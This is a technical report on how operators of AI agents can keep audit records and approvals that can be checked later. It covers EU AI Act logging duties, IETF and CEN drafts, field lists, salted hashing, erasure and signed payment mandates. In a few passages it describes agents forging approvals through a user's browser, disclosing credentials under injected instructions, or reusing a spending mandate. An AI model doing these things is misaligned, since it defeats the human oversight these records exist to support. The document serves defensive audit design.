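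The contents list of the 2025 draft, in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), sorts the triggers for a log entry into three groups: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The first group includes software errors, user requests and the results of those requests. The second covers attacks, unwanted bias or drift in the model's behaviour that monitoring may detect. Further clauses cover required and recommended information, storage, and third-party access to the logs. No heading deals specifically with tool calls, so an email sent by an agent would presumably have to count as the result of a user request. An operator would need to read the clause itself to see whether that entry includes the recipient.

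The European draft is earlier in the process. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of prEN 18229-1 from Europe's main standards organisations, went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and a catalogue entry lists its planned publication date as 30 May 2027. That would leave the Commission about six months to review it before the Annex III date. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), AI Act drafts that do well at enquiry can skip the final vote, which would speed up publication but leave known criticisms unresolved until the next version.

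Several details of prEN 18229-1 matter for claims about agents, though all of them could change:

- An "event" includes an expected change that does not occur. An approval that should have come before an email but never did could therefore count as an event to log.
- The draft ties logging to the harm a system could cause. Where harm would be irreversible, the provider must retain logs until someone could identify the harm and attribute it. If an agent emailed a client's medical report to a stranger, that could take much longer than six months.
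- "Traceability" under Article 12 means that the system's own logs allow a provider or authority to reconstruct how it was functioning. They can then verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.
- "Integrity" means accuracy and completeness together, a definition the draft takes from an existing information security standard. Engineers who sign their logs often use the word only to mean that nobody has changed the entries since. An operator that claims "integrity" should specify which of the two it means.

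CEN and CENELEC adopted a related standard, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The standard covers a provider's quality management system, and prEN 18229-1 relies on it, but it is not a logging standard. A supplier that advertises compliance with "the adopted EU AI standard" may have good internal procedures and still keep a poor log.

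### Drafts and voluntary schemes outside the Act

Zhao and colleagues read two drafts from the US standards agency NIST in September 2026 and found limits that matter for agents. NIST AI 300-1 covers documentation only of datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. An operator could follow it closely without documenting the approval step or the limits on the email tool. NIST AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. It applies to claims about test results, but has little bearing on whether a person approved an email in March.

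Guidance from OWASP, a software security non-profit, comes closer to the firm's problem. In its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of security risks, the entry on tool misuse recommends logging the arguments of each call, such as an email's recipient. The minimum audit fields in AIMS, a draft on agent authorization from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), include the requested action but not its arguments. AIMS does require that audit records "MUST be tamper-evident", and it does not accept a confirmation click alone as authorization. These requirements bind only those who choose to implement the draft, and its text may still change.

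AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, also calls for tamper-evident logs. A certificate covering this requirement would be useful evidence that the operator could detect later edits to the log, but not that the log was complete.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, is an agreement among researchers, companies and government institutes on priorities for AI safety research. Its companion report on agents lists auditability as the third of ten principles, separate from traceable identity, legibility and human oversight. The separation makes sense because a firm may know which agent sent an email and still have no record of who approved it. The principles are not rules, and Bengio and colleagues say that some of the practices behind them are more mature than others. They also argue that no single actor can make agents reliable and secure, because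 responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects.

This division of responsibility causes a problem when an agent at one company calls a service at another, because each company keeps its own log in its own format. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group to address it. Existing tools can record a request, a permission or a system's behaviour, but according to Kühlewind they lack a shared way to connect the user's intent, the chain of delegation, the permissions and the resulting actions across organisations. The proposed group would define a common data model for audit records and a way to pass audit context from one service to the next, for example in web requests.

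The proposal had backers from Ericsson and Microsoft and an expected attendance of about 100. It was listed as "Proposed" when last updated on 28 May 2026. Even an approved working group would start with a charter and no finished specification, so an operator can't meet an "AUDIT requirement", and a supplier that advertises one is describing something that doesn't exist yet.

| Status | Document | What it contributes on records |
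|---|---|---|
| Binding law, not yet applicable | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logging by high-risk systems; providers and deployers keep logs under their control for at least six months. From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Adopted standard | EN 18286:2026 | Quality management for providers; no detailed logging rules |
| Final draft, publication to be checked | ISO/IEC 24970 | Triggers for log entries, their contents, storage and access |
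| Draft | prEN 18229-1 | Logging for Article 12, with requirements that depend on possible harm |
| Draft | NIST AI 300-1 and AI 200-2 | Documentation of datasets and models; evaluation |
| Draft | AIMS (IETF) | Minimum audit fields and tamper-evident records for those who implement it |
| Proposal for a working group | AUDIT (IETF) | A planned common format for audit records across organisations |
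| Voluntary guidance | OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Logging of tool arguments, as a security measure |
| Voluntary principles | Singapore Consensus companion report | Auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents |
| Voluntary certification | AIUC-1 | Tamper-evident logs |

### Is compliance with Article 12 enough?

An operator of a high-risk agent might reasonably object that it doesn't need to match records to claims separately, because the law will already require logs, and logs that satisfy a regulator should satisfy a customer.

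In the March example, suppose the Act's logging duties covered the firm's agent, and the claim and the 6 March email to press@example.net dated from 2028. The harness automatically logs the email with the time, the recipient and the click in the chat interface. That entry could well serve the purposes in Article 12, but it isn't enough to determine whether the email met policy P-7, which requires a grant.

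Articles 19 and 26(6) concern logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The grant log and the gateway's delivery log come from other systems, so the firm could probably delete both without breaching either article, unless the provider supplies the authorization server and gateway as parts of the high-risk system. After deleting them, the firm would still comply with the logging duties but have only the harness's log entry for the email. If six months was an appropriate retention period for the agent's purpose, the firm could delete that entry too in September 2028, before a customer asked about the email in October.

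A fixed list of records would suit few of the systems Article 12 has to cover, which are as different as an agent that ranks job applicants and software that reads medical scans. aai-institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Providers can therefore keep good logs or poor ones. Under prEN 18229-1, a provider would decide what to log partly from the hazardous situations it has identified. If it counted the disclosure of a document without approval as one of them, its logs might contain much of what is needed to check the March claim.

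Still, a regulator and a customer would ask different questions. The draft's definition of traceability concerns whether the system ran as the marketed version and within its intended purpose, while a customer wants to know whether a person approved each email. The two questions overlap more if the provider's instructions for use state that the agent sends attachments only after approval, but the evidence would still be logs that the system wrote about itself. Zhao and colleagues found the same gap in the drafts they read from NIST, the IETF and OWASP. Those drafts describe what a system should record or make possible, but don't identify the records that would settle a particular claim.

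The operator therefore has to start with the claim, identify the records needed to check it, and then see which of those its Article 12 logs already contain. For the March claim, the firm would need to extend its retention rule to the grant log and the delivery log, and base the retention period on how long a customer has to dispute an email.

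## Choosing what each record contains

One way to choose a record's fields is to go through the claim the record is meant to support, phrase by phrase, and ask which recorded value would establish each part. This is safer than relying on the logging software's default fields, which may not fit the claim.

To check the March claim, a record needs an agent identifier and version for "the document agent", a result from the mail gateway for "sent", and the attachment's hash for "with an attachment". For "to an address outside example-firm.com", the record needs the full address of every recipient, including blind copies. For the period the claim covers, it needs a time with its time zone. For "met policy P-7, version 3", it needs the identifier of a grant, which leads to a separate record with its own approver, recipient, hash and time.

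The same exercise also shows what the firm can leave out. An auditor can settle this claim without the body of the email, the employee's instructions or the model's reasoning, which are the parts most likely to contain a client's secrets.

### When one field is missing

The result from Nian and colleagues that one missing field can make a rule undecidable has a short proof. Let F be the set of fields a rule needs, and let R₁ to Rₙ be the fields that the records preserve about each of the n events that bear on it. Then:

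F ⊄ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ ⇒ the rule is undecidable

This follows almost directly from their definition, which counts a rule as decidable only if the records together contain every field it needs. They concede that the result isn't deep, but it matters in practice. If the firm's systems logged ten million events in March and none included an email's recipient, nobody could tell from those logs which emails were external.

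The fields can be spread across several logs. The gateway's entry can supply a recipient that the harness left out, provided the auditor can tell that both entries concern the same email. The auditor has to check for missing fields email by email, because a field recorded for one email may be missing for others. If only one email out of 400 has a recorded recipient, the rule is no longer undecidable under the formula, but the auditor still can't judge the other 399.

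The definition is also stricter than some disputes require. If no system recorded attachment hashes in March, P-7 is undecidable by the definition because it needs that field. But if a complete grant log has no grant of any kind for press@example.net, the email of 6 March violated P-7 whatever the attachment was. A missing field therefore always prevents a finding of compliance, but not always a finding of violation.

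Operators have to choose the fields before the period starts. Nian and colleagues point out that no later analysis can recover a field that every entry omitted and that left no trace in the surviving content.

### Five dimensions and two scores

In Nian and colleagues' framework, an audit verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, who or what was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on a different property of the records, which they call a dimension of auditability. They give two metrics for each dimension.

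| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics | What the firm would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of needed fields present for each recorded action | Recipient and attachment hash of each email |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases observed; amount of activity in the missing phases | Blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
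| Policy checkability | Can the records settle compliance? | Share of rules the records can decide; delay before a violation shows in them | Policy version and grant identifier |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered | The employee, the agent and any agent it delegated to |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Strength of protection, from none to signed entries; time needed to verify it | Signatures or links between entries |

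Lifecycle coverage is easy to overlook. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy, changes the content, tries again and gets a person's approval. A log with only the final email would look the same as one from a run that was never blocked. Even a good log may not show whether a missing phase never happened or was just not recorded. As a possible remedy, Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

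The two metrics for action recoverability are simple to calculate. Suppose the agent sent four external emails and three appear in the records:

action coverage = recorded actions / relevant actions = 3/4 = 0.75

As with Brömme's ratio, the count of relevant actions has to come from outside the log under test. Record fidelity then measures how complete the three entries are. Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct an email: time, sender, recipient and attachment hash. The first entry has all four, the second lacks the hash, and the third has only the time:

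record fidelity = (4/4 + 3/4 + 1/4) / 3 ≈ 0.67

The unlogged email doesn't lower this score, because fidelity measures only recorded actions. The firm could raise fidelity to 0.875 by deleting the third entry, but coverage would fall to 0.5. An operator that reports either score should therefore report both.

An average also doesn't show which fields are missing from which emails. With 400 emails, a fidelity of 0.75 might mean that every email lacks its attachment hash, so the auditor can't confirm that any of them complied. It could also mean that 200 emails have every field and 200 have half of them, so the auditor can judge at least the 200 complete ones. Nian and colleagues let each operator set its own thresholds and give no guidance on the values. The March claim covers every email, so it effectively sets the thresholds at 1 for the fields P-7 needs.

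The framework is useful as a checklist, but it has had little testing. Nian and colleagues haven't used it to fully audit a deployed system, and they argue only informally that five dimensions are enough.

### Five published field lists

An operator may prefer to adopt an existing list of fields. Five candidate lists differ most on the arguments that determine what an action does.

Control AU-3 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, sets the most general requirements. It requires audit records to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any individuals, subjects or objects associated with it. The control doesn't mention an action's arguments, though on a broad reading an email's recipient could count as one of those identities.

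AIMS, the IETF draft on agent identity and authorization, is more specific to agents. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, list seven minimum items for an audit event:

- the authenticated agent identifier
- the user or system for which the agent acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorization decision
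- the time and a correlation identifier
- any assessment of the agent's software, environment or risk that influenced the decision
- any revocation or other remedial step, with its cause

An entry could contain all seven items on the list and still show only that the agent had permission to use the email tool at 10:02. The draft separately requires enough monitoring to reconstruct the agent's behaviour. For an email, that would surely include the recipient, but an operator working from the list alone could miss this.

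The list comes from version 03 of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth, by Kasselman and colleagues, dated 6 July 2026. The IETF's working group on the identity of software workloads has since adopted the draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, so operators should check the list against the newer version.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's version, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. For a tool call, the format requires the tool's name and a single hash of all the arguments, and it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. In the paper's sample trail for a £500 payment, one entry lists the amount as an estimated cost, but no entry shows the payee in readable form.

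A single hash of all the arguments is also hard to check, because an auditor needs every argument exactly as the agent sent it, including the full body of the email. The gateway's log might supply the recipient and the attachment hash but not the body, so the auditor couldn't recompute the hash. A separate hash for each effect-setting argument would avoid this. Sharif allows operators to keep the raw data in another system, linked by the record's identifier, but the auditor would then need access to that system too.

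*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a February 2026 draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, takes the opposite approach. It requires every tool-call entry to include the arguments in their original structure, so anyone reading the log can see an email's recipient. However, the time is optional, and the argument for an attachment may be only a file name such as "summary.pdf". Someone could change that file after the agent sent it, so the firm would need to add a hash of the file's contents even though its log already met the draft's requirement for full arguments.

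OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software, has conventions for generative AI. In the versions from late 2025, the arguments and results of a tool call are opt-in fields because they may contain sensitive data. Two operators could therefore both follow the conventions while only one records recipients.

| Field list | What it records about a tool call | Recipient | Attachment |
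|---|---|---|---|
| AU-3 | Type, time, place, source and outcome of the event; identities involved | Only on a broad reading | Only on a broad reading |
| AIMS, July 2026 | Agent, user, tool, action, decision, time and correlation identifier | Omitted | Omitted |
| Agent Audit Trail | Agent and version, tool, time, outcome and stage | Inside one hash of all arguments | Inside one hash of all arguments |
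| Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Tool and full arguments; time optional | Readable | As the agent named it, which may be only a file name |
| OpenTelemetry, late 2025 | Operation, tool and call identifier | Opt-in | Opt-in |

Recording the full arguments of each tool call adds little delay. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program some of them built, which intercepts each call and records its full arguments, output, time and policy decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to reply. The records also need little storage. Sharif estimates 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that produces 10,000 records a day. Privacy is a better reason than speed or storage to leave the arguments out, and it affects how operators should store them.

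### Four types of record and the identifier that joins them

One entry about an email can't easily contain the request that led to it, the permission for it and any delegation along the way, because these happen at different times and often in different systems. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual IETF draft, propose four types of record:

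- An interaction record captures an exchange with the user or between agents, such as Alvarez's request to send the document.
- An authorization transition record captures a change in what the agent may do, including grants, revocations and expiries. At the firm, the grant at 10:02:11 would produce one.
- An action record captures an operation where it took effect, such as the email at the gateway.
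- A delegation record captures the transfer of authority from one party to another, with its scope and limits. The firm would need one if its agent asked a second agent to send the email.

With a complete, ordered set of authorization transition records, an auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment.

The draft is somewhat inconsistent about who writes action records. Its overview says the agent does. Its definitions say the records are made at the boundary where the action took effect, and that tools and services should record each request as they observe it. Recording at the boundary suits the firm better because the gateway would then write the records. The draft's sample action record has the same gap as AIMS. It shows that an agent created a calendar event, but not the event's date or guests.

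A correlation identifier links related records. In the draft's samples, every record in a piece of work has the same trace identifier, so an auditor can collect them. Each record also has a parent identifier that points to an earlier event, which lets the auditor put the records in causal order. The identifiers travel with each request, for example in a web header or an access token (a digital pass that lets software use a service), so companies don't need a shared database.

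Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate the need with a flight booking. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight, the agent contacts a booking agency's agent, and that agent contacts an airline's. The user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Three separate logs might each show a successful booking. An auditor can find the step at which "cheap" became "business class" if the logs share a trace identifier and also record the fare each agent requested, since the identifier would be of little help without the fares.

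Joining records can reveal problems that no single record shows. In the draft's samples, the calendar event and the record of the user approving write access to the calendar have the same trace identifier, but the event has a time of 10:00 and the approval 10:02. If these records were real, the agent would have acted two minutes before the approval. The order is probably accidental, since the samples only illustrate formats.

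A correlation identifier doesn't prove that two records concern the same action, because any system that receives the identifier can copy it into an entry. The auditor should also check that the recipients and attachment hashes agree. The chain breaks if a participant drops the identifier or keeps no record, and Kühlewind and Birkholz say their architecture doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened. An email gateway may have no field for the firm's identifier, in which case the harness can record the message ID from the email's header, which mail systems commonly log, alongside its own identifier.

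Agents need lasting identifiers too. AIMS requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for as long as the agent's identity exists. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft for platforms that host many agents for each customer, also forbids reassigning identifiers. Otherwise, a record from March could appear to describe an agent that the firm installed in June.

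### The record of email tx-19

The 4 March email to the outside lawyer has the correlation identifier tx-19. The table shows a complete harness record for that email, with placeholders for the lawyer's address, the hash, and the identifiers of the request and grant.

| Field | Value | Use to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation identifier | tx-19 | Finds the matching grant and gateway entry |
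| Parent | request-88 | Leads to the employee's request |
| Time | 2026-03-04T10:02:14Z | Places the email in March; "Z" means UTC |
| Writer | document agent's harness | Shows that this is not an independent record |
| Agent | doc-agent/2.4.1 | Identifies the agent and its version |
| User | user:alvarez | Names the employee for whom the agent acted, who may not be the approver |
| Action | send email | Distinguishes sending from drafting or reading |
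| Recipients | counsel@lawfirm.example; no copies | Shows that the email was external; allows comparison with the grant |
| Attachment | SHA-256: 4b7e… | Allows comparison with the grant and the gateway's own hash |
| Policy | P-7, version 3 | Identifies the rule the harness applied |
| Grant | grant-31 | Points to the authorization server's record |
| Stage | before sending | Shows that the entry records an attempt |

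The last field matters because the gateway didn't log the delivery until 10:02:15, a second after the harness wrote this entry. The harness should therefore record the result in a second entry under tx-19 when the gateway replies. If the harness crashes after sending the email but before recording the result, the auditor can still see from the first entry that there may be an email to look for. Sharif's format requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, but only for high-risk systems.

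Writing "no copies" is better than leaving the field blank, since a blank could also mean that the harness doesn't record copies.

Several fields are only pointers or statements by the harness. "grant-31" doesn't prove that a person approved anything, and the harness could have written "P-7, version 3" without applying the policy. The auditor has to look up the grant at the authorization server and compare its recipient and hash with those in this record and the gateway's record.

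### How long to keep records

Published advice on how long to keep records varies. Birkholz and colleagues recommend at least 12 months, after comparing the requirements of several security and regulatory frameworks. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, while AIMS leaves the period to the operator's security policy.

A claim that depends on several logs can be fully checked only until the shortest retention period ends. If the firm keeps the harness log for a year but its mail service keeps delivery records for 90 days, the delivery records from 1 March will be gone around 30 May. The firm could avoid this by exporting all three logs soon after the month ends. It also needs a way to suspend deletion when someone disputes an email.

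Different fields can have different retention periods. The firm might delete prompts and email bodies after a few weeks but keep recipients, hashes and grant identifiers until the time for disputes has passed.

### Keeping personal data out of the log

The data minimisation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with this principle. They suggest selective recording, redaction, access controls and cryptographic methods, but haven't established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. Starting from a claim helps a firm apply the principle because it can then give a specific reason for each field it keeps.

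Some data, such as access tokens, don't belong in a log, since a person who copied a token from the log might be able to use it. Kasselman and colleagues repeat existing security advice to log a token's identifier or hash instead.

The correlation identifier can also disclose information. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a company receiving it, together with the chain of earlier participants, can learn who took part and roughly how large the task was. Services that see the same identifier can link a user's activities. The draft suggests using a different identifier for each service when the services don't need to match records, or replacing the chain of participants with an opaque value at the company's boundary.

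Hashing is a common way to keep a value out of a log while allowing an auditor to check it later, but it doesn't hide a value that someone can guess. Suppose a log contains the hash of a client's ten-digit phone number. There are 10 billion possible numbers, and an attacker with a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all:

10¹⁰ candidates / 10⁹ hashes per second = 10 seconds

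Email addresses may be even easier to find. An attacker with a list of 50,000 likely recipients could try them all in about 50 millionths of a second. A hash of the full content is also vulnerable if an attacker can list the likely contents, hash each one and look for a match. Sharif's draft says that such a hash "cannot be reversed to recover the original data", which is true only in the sense that nobody can run the calculation backwards. If the only unknowns in a payment are the payee and the amount, 1,000 known payees and a million possible amounts make a billion combinations, which would take one second to try.

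The remedy is to add a secret random value before hashing. Instead of storing H(x), where x is the phone number and H is the hash function, the system stores:

H(r ‖ x)

Here r is a fresh random value of, say, 128 bits, and ‖ means that the system joins the two values before hashing them. An attacker now has to guess r as well as x. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of r, and trying them all at a billion a second would take around 10²² years. To check the record, an authorised auditor receives r and x, recalculates the hash and compares it with the stored one.

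The random value r must stay secret and separate from the log. If the firm stores r beside the hash, an attacker can include it in each guess and will again need only ten seconds. Password systems, by contrast, often store the random value (the "salt") with the hash, because the salt is meant to prevent attackers from using tables calculated in advance.

A fresh random value for each record also makes matching harder. If the harness and the authorization server each hash the lawyer's address with their own random value, the results will differ, and the auditor can't compare them without both values. The firm could instead give both systems the same secret key for hashing addresses. The same address would then produce the same hash in both systems, but anyone who obtained the key could test guesses against every record. For a small number of emails, it may be simpler to store readable addresses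 and restrict access to the log.

### Erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as legal obligations and legal claims. This conflicts with logs in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, because deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes.

Sharif's solution is a tombstone, an entry that replaces the deleted one. It keeps the original identifier, time and links, gives the reason for deletion, and stores the hash of the deleted entry so that software can account for the break. The draft also recommends keeping any hash of the full content. But these hashes include no secret random value, so someone who can guess the deleted details can confirm the guess, and the erasure may fail.

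A better arrangement is to keep personal data out of the chained log from the start. The log contains only the hash H(r ‖ x), while a separate, restricted store holds the personal data x and the random value r. To erase the data, the firm deletes both x and r from that store and from any backups. The log stays intact, and nobody can practically use the remaining hash to test a guess about x. The hash may still count as personal data, which the firm's lawyers would need to assess.

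Erasure can also remove evidence. If the firm deletes the recipient of an email in March and no other record preserves it, an auditor can no longer confirm that the email complied with P-7. A firm could also use an erasure request as a pretext for removing an unapproved email. It should therefore record who authorised each deletion and which fields it affected. Where the law allows, it should also have an auditor check the affected emails before the deletion.

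## Recording approvals so that they can be checked

Many agents ask for approval in their own interface. A dialog appears in the chat window, the employee clicks "approve", and the harness logs the click. The dialog can prevent mistakes, because the employee may notice an error such as a wrong address. But the logged click is weak evidence of approval, because the harness that wrote it is part of what the auditor is checking.

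The entry may also not show what the person approved. In Zhao and colleagues' sample entry for the 6 March email to press@example.net, the confirmation consists of an account name and a time. The recipient and the attachment hash appear elsewhere in the entry, as arguments of the tool call. The entry would look the same whether Alvarez saw the full address or only the words "Send the summary?"

Zhao and colleagues prove that such a record can't support a claim like the firm's. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each email with its arguments, and only the operator's own records show that one email was approved in March. The harness could have written the same entry whether or not a person approved the email. An auditor would see identical records in both cases and have to reach the same verdict, so a verdict of "supported" would be wrong if nobody had approved it.

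Kasselman and colleagues take the same position in section 10.7 of the AIMS draft. Confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and the agent has to link each one to a grant from the authorization server.

### From a click to a grant

AIMS builds on OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give software limited access to a service without handing over a password. Section 10.4 describes how an agent gets permission from a user. At the firm, it would work like this:

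1. The harness sends Alvarez's browser to the authorization server with a request for permission.
2. Alvarez signs in there, preferably with a method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and approves the request on the server's own page.
3. The server logs the grant and returns a code to the harness through the browser.
4. The harness proves the agent's identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
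5. The agent's software presents the token to the mail service, which checks it before sending the email.

The server now holds a record that the harness didn't write, and an auditor can compare it with the email. But an agent that controls Alvarez's browser could still press the button while he is signed in. Asking for a passkey or fingerprint at each approval would make that harder. Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the model any credentials, because malicious instructions in a document could make it disclose them.

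Section 10.4 also lets an agent obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. P-7 excludes these grants, but both routes produce valid tokens, so the grant log has to record which route the agent used and who approved the grant.

### Separating the agent from its user

When an agent acts for a user, its access token identifies both. Under AIMS, the field "client_id" contains the agent's identifier and "sub", short for subject, contains the user's. A service has to consider both when deciding whether to allow a request.

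Agents often impersonate their users instead, for example by operating a website through the user's browser session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that outside services can't detect this. If the document agent worked this way, the gateway might log its emails as Alvarez's own, and an auditor couldn't tell which ones P-7 covered. The paper proposes explicit delegation, where the token identifies both the user and the agent from the first step.

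In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues argue more broadly that agents need authenticated delegation so that other parties can verify who authorized an agent to act. An outside law firm that received a request from the document agent could then check that the agent was acting for Alvarez without relying on the agent's own claim. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. OpenID Connect already provides a token with information about a human user, and they propose extending this to agents. A person with several agents could also set one policy for all of them at a central server.

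People in the field disagree about how well existing standards can handle agents. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth assumes a person consents at one moment and authority passes once, to one piece of software, and that agents break both assumptions. Lombardo, who co-wrote the AIMS draft, argues in *Assembly Required* that most of the parts exist and that the industry has an "assembly gap", though he too lists approval in the middle of a task as a real gap. His view seems right for one agent working for one employee, since a standard token can already identify both. The criticism in *AI Identity* is stronger when several agents share a task.

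### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose Alvarez allows the document agent to send three documents to the outside lawyer before 18:00. The document agent hands one of them to a separate mail agent, with permission to send it before 11:00. For an auditor to trace the email back to Alvarez, each permission should fit inside the one before it:

a ∈ Sₙ ⊆ Sₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ S₀

Here, a is the email, S₀ is everything Alvarez approved, and Sₙ is what the last agent in the chain may do. An email sent at 10:30 with the right document satisfies the condition. If the document agent had allowed the mail agent to email any lawyer, the chain would be faulty, even though an email to the right lawyer would still fall within Alvarez's approval.

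*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to OpenID Connect, requires systems to validate the whole delegation chain and forbids anyone from passing on more permission than they hold. It also recommends a time limit on each delegation. But companies have no standard format for recording these chains, so an auditor may find a valid permission for the last agent but be unable to connect it to a person. According to *AI Identity*, a NIST project and industry guidance both treat the lack of a standard format as an obstacle to business adoption.

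Tokens also make poor long-term records because they expire quickly. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, notes that AIMS lists what to log about an authorization decision but defines no lasting signed record of it. Munoz proposes a "permit", a signed record of the decision that contains a hash of the request's contents. For delegated work, a chain of hashes links each permit to the previous one. A permit can record an automatic decision, so an auditor still has to find out whether a person made the decision. The draft comes from one company, was due to expire on 15 November 2026, and isn't a standard, but operators can borrow its design.

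### Binding an approval to exact arguments

A complete chain is of little use if the first approval was too broad. An OAuth token often contains only a general permission, such as "send email". If Alvarez approved that in January, every email in March could have a valid grant from a person even though nobody had approved any of the recipients.

The difficulty is partly timing, because the agent may choose the recipient long after the employee signed in. AIMS suggests using CIBA, an existing protocol that can ask the user for approval through a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues concede that CIBA isn't well suited to mid-task approvals, since the agent's side has to start the exchange. Minutes from a June meeting of the working group (IETF, 2026) mention some debate over whether the application should handle late approvals instead.

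Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose that the service carrying out the action should demand the approval. Applied to an email, their procedure has six main steps:

1. The agent asks the mail service to send a document to the lawyer.
2. The mail service holds the email and returns a challenge, a signed description of this one email with its recipient and attachment hash.
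3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to an application that takes it to the authorization server.
4. The server checks the signature, works out who has to approve, and asks that person, using the details in the challenge.
5. If the person approves, the server issues a token for that email. It may narrow the permission but not widen it.
6. The mail service compares the token with the email and sends it only if they match.

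The approver therefore relies on the mail service's description. An agent under an attacker's control couldn't show Alvarez "summary for the lawyer" while asking to send a client file to a newspaper. In the draft's example, the action is a £5,000 payment to Example Ltd. The challenge is valid for five minutes and the token for two. If the agent changed the amount to £6,000 after the approval, the payment service would have to refuse the payment. The approver can be someone other than the user, such as a manager or the owner of the data.

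The draft defines the challenge for web requests, so a firm whose gateway accepts only ordinary mail traffic would need to put a web service in front of it before using this for email. The draft also advises against logging the details of an approved action unless necessary, because they can be sensitive. Checking the March claim requires the recipient and the hash, so the authorization server should keep both. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 27 December 2026, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

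### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping. Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards (PPC Land, *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments*, 2026). The alliance is using AP2 and a contribution from Mastercard as a starting point for its own payment specifications.

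AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens when the buyer is present. The merchant signs a description of the checkout that includes the items and the price. The shopping agent then passes the details to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model. The screen displays the purchase, checks the buyer's identity and creates two signed mandates. The Checkout Mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

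Both mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout. If the price rose from $199 to $299 after the buyer approved, the hash of the new checkout wouldn't match the one in the mandates, and the merchant would have to reject the purchase. The merchant and the payment processor also return signed receipts. In a dispute, an investigator recalculates the hash from the checkout, compares it with both mandates, and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate.

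The strength of this evidence depends on who signs. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the buyer to sign with a credential from an issuer outside the agent, or the agent's provider to sign with its own key after obtaining consent on its own screen. The second option is simpler to run, but the company that supplied the agent then also writes the approval record, as with a click in the chat window. The provider's signature prevents others from altering the mandate but doesn't prove that the buyer saw anything. An auditor should ask who holds the key and who runs the screen.

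### Approving each action or a batch

AP2 also covers purchases made while the buyer is away. The buyer signs an "open" mandate that sets limits, and the agent later signs the final purchase. In the documentation's example, the open mandate allows one pair of a particular shoe from one merchant, for up to $200, within an hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199. An auditor can check the price, merchant and time against the limits, but the buyer never sees the final checkout.

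An agent might also use such a mandate twice and spend $398 under a $200 limit. AP2 forbids the agent to try a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first, and payment companies may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. The auditor should therefore check each purchase and count how many times each approval was used.

An operator can choose between three ways of asking for approval:

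| Form of approval | What the person sees | What the auditor compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | One recipient and one document | The email with its own grant | Frequent requests may lead people to stop reading |
| A listed batch | One recipient and a list of documents | The email's recipient and attachment hash with the list | One careless approval covers the whole list |
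| Limits set in advance | Conditions, such as a price cap | The action with each condition, and the number of uses | The person never sees the final action |

P-7 accepts the first two. It excludes the third because the grant has to include the attachment's hash, which the approver can't know before the document exists.

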